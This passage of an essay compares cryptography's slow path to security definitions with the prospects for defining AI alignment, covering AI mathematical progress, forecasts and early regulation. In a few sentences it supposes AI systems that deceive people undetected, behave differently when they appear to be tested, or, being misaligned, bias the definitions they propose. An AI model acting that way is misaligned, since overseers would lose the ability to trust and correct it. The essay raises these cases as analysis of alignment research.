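Alignment research has far more people than cryptography had in 1982, but a shortage of people may not have caused cryptography's long waits for definitions. In Rogaway's view, authenticated encryption took so long to define mainly because nobody noticed that it needed a definition. A bigger field has more people who might notice such a gap, provided they are funded to look for it.

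Even theorists don't always reward work on definitions. *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (2010), a blog post about theoretical computer science, says that a paper containing only a new definition would be very unlikely to get into a leading conference. Goldwasser and Micali published their definition with a scheme and a proof. Alignment researchers who have only a definition will find it harder to publish, so funding would probably help most if it paid people to work on definitions for several years without results.

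### Can AI systems do the work?

AI systems have become very good at solving mathematical problems that someone else has stated. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, had corrected many of the problems in between and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that the Lean proof checker can verify. OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

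Most of Bellare and colleagues' 1998 work was of this kind. Once somebody has written down six definitions, each of the 30 questions about whether one definition implies another has a definite answer, and a proof checker can confirm it. An AI system might answer all 30 in an afternoon.

Systems that can only work from existing definitions could save only time that comes after the first definition. Public-key encryption took 22 years to get from the problem to the 1998 comparison, and 16 of those years came after the first definition, so such systems could have saved at most about three quarters of the time. For authenticated encryption, only six of the 30 years to 2006 came after the first definition, so they could have saved at most a fifth.

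Open-ended research is a better test of whether AI systems can choose definitions, but there is little evidence so far. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished machine-learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and newer models may do better. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

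Choosing the definition mattered most in 1982. *Psst—It's The Definition*, a post about Goldwasser and Micali's Turing Award, credits the award mainly to their creating the right definition and less to any deep theorem, though the definition needed more work afterwards.

AI systems could still plausibly help with the choice. Rogaway thinks people can judge a definition only in retrospect. His example is the definition of a good block cipher as one that looks like a random permutation. It gives the attacker unrealistic powers, but cryptographers kept it because ciphers such as AES seem to meet it, it leads to simple proofs, and weaker definitions turned out to be less useful. AI systems could gather this kind of experience much faster. They might write a hundred candidate definitions of "no hidden abilities", train small models to meet each one, and search for models that meet the definition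 but still have hidden abilities.

Somebody would have to decide whether the models found this way were really hiding anything, which no proof checker can do. If the systems proposing definitions are misaligned, they may also have an interest in the answer. People would have to read the final definition closely, so it would need to be short.

If AI systems halved the remaining time, the range of 2031 to 2045, which assumes a 2016 start, would become roughly 2029 to 2036. This new range is also just arithmetic, and no study supports the factor of two.

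### What could make it slower

Public-key encryption consists of the same three procedures today as in 1982, but AI systems have changed much faster. A definition written a few years ago for a chatbot that answers one question would not cover agents that work for hours, use other software and pass messages to one another. Key exchange is the closest parallel in cryptography, since its adversary can run many conversations at once, and it is the one case where researchers never settled on a single model.

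Rogaway wrote in 2004 that cryptography was already in a "crisis of complexity", and that for the most ambitious goals he no longer found what people called definitions and proofs convincing. Ran Canetti and others had proposed a general remedy. Researchers describe an ideal version of a task, for example a trusted person who collects votes and announces only the total, and call a real protocol secure if it is at least as secure as the ideal version. This replaces many separate definitions with one. Rogaway admired the work but found the general definition long, hard to understand and sometimes far from any intuitive idea of the goal. Alignment researchers could borrow the approach only if they could describe an ideal assistant, which is most of the problem they started with.

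Commercial secrecy could also slow agreement, since researchers can't test a definition on systems they aren't allowed to examine. The largest obstacle is probably the lack of an easy way to test whether a definition works. Cryptographers learned that a definition was too weak when a system met it and still leaked a secret. But if a model meets a definition of honesty and still deceives people skilfully, they may not notice.

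### Set against the forecasts

The companies' own targets are earlier than every date in the table of estimates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic expects that during 2027, if current trends hold, systems will be capable of tasks that take a person weeks (*When AI builds itself*, June 2026).

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also estimates fast growth, with the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubling every 4 to 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026). METR put this length at 16 hours or more for a model it evaluated in March 2026. At that rate, seven doublings from 16 hours would reach about 2,000 hours, a person's working year, in the second half of 2028. This simple extrapolation is shaky because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

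Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert puts artificial general intelligence at 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, at 2047. Both figures assume that it arrives before 2100, and a system qualifies only if it beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

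On the slow forecasts, a first definition would probably arrive in time, with a few years to spare if we count from 2016. A standard that requires it would be late unless we count from 2001. On the fast forecasts, even the definition would be late by two years or more. These gaps are rough because the forecasts describe different milestones. But agreeing on a common definition of alignment before 2028 would require a pace that only public-key encryption and signatures have come close to, and alignment research would have to match it from a very recent start.

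### If the systems come first

People used ciphers for centuries before anyone defined their security, and banks relied on CBC-MAC long before it had a proof. They could manage without definitions or proofs because they could replace a broken scheme, though replacing it didn't protect messages that somebody had already recorded. A developer can also withdraw a misaligned model, but this prevents serious harm only if people notice the failure in time.

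Until researchers agree on a definition of "aligned", companies will have to make release decisions without one, and regulators will have to write rules about narrower properties. For basic cryptographic tools, Rogaway advises choosing a simple, pessimistic definition over a complicated one that may be more faithful. A rule in that spirit might fail any model that behaves differently when it appears to be under test, whatever the reason. Some harmless models would fail too.

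Early rules would also contain mistakes. Rogaway expects errors in the first version of any complex definition and thinks they detract little from a good one, since researchers eventually find and correct them. Regulators may find it harder to correct mistakes. When NIST tried to relax one excessive requirement for SHA-3, people suspected sabotage, and NIST kept the requirement.
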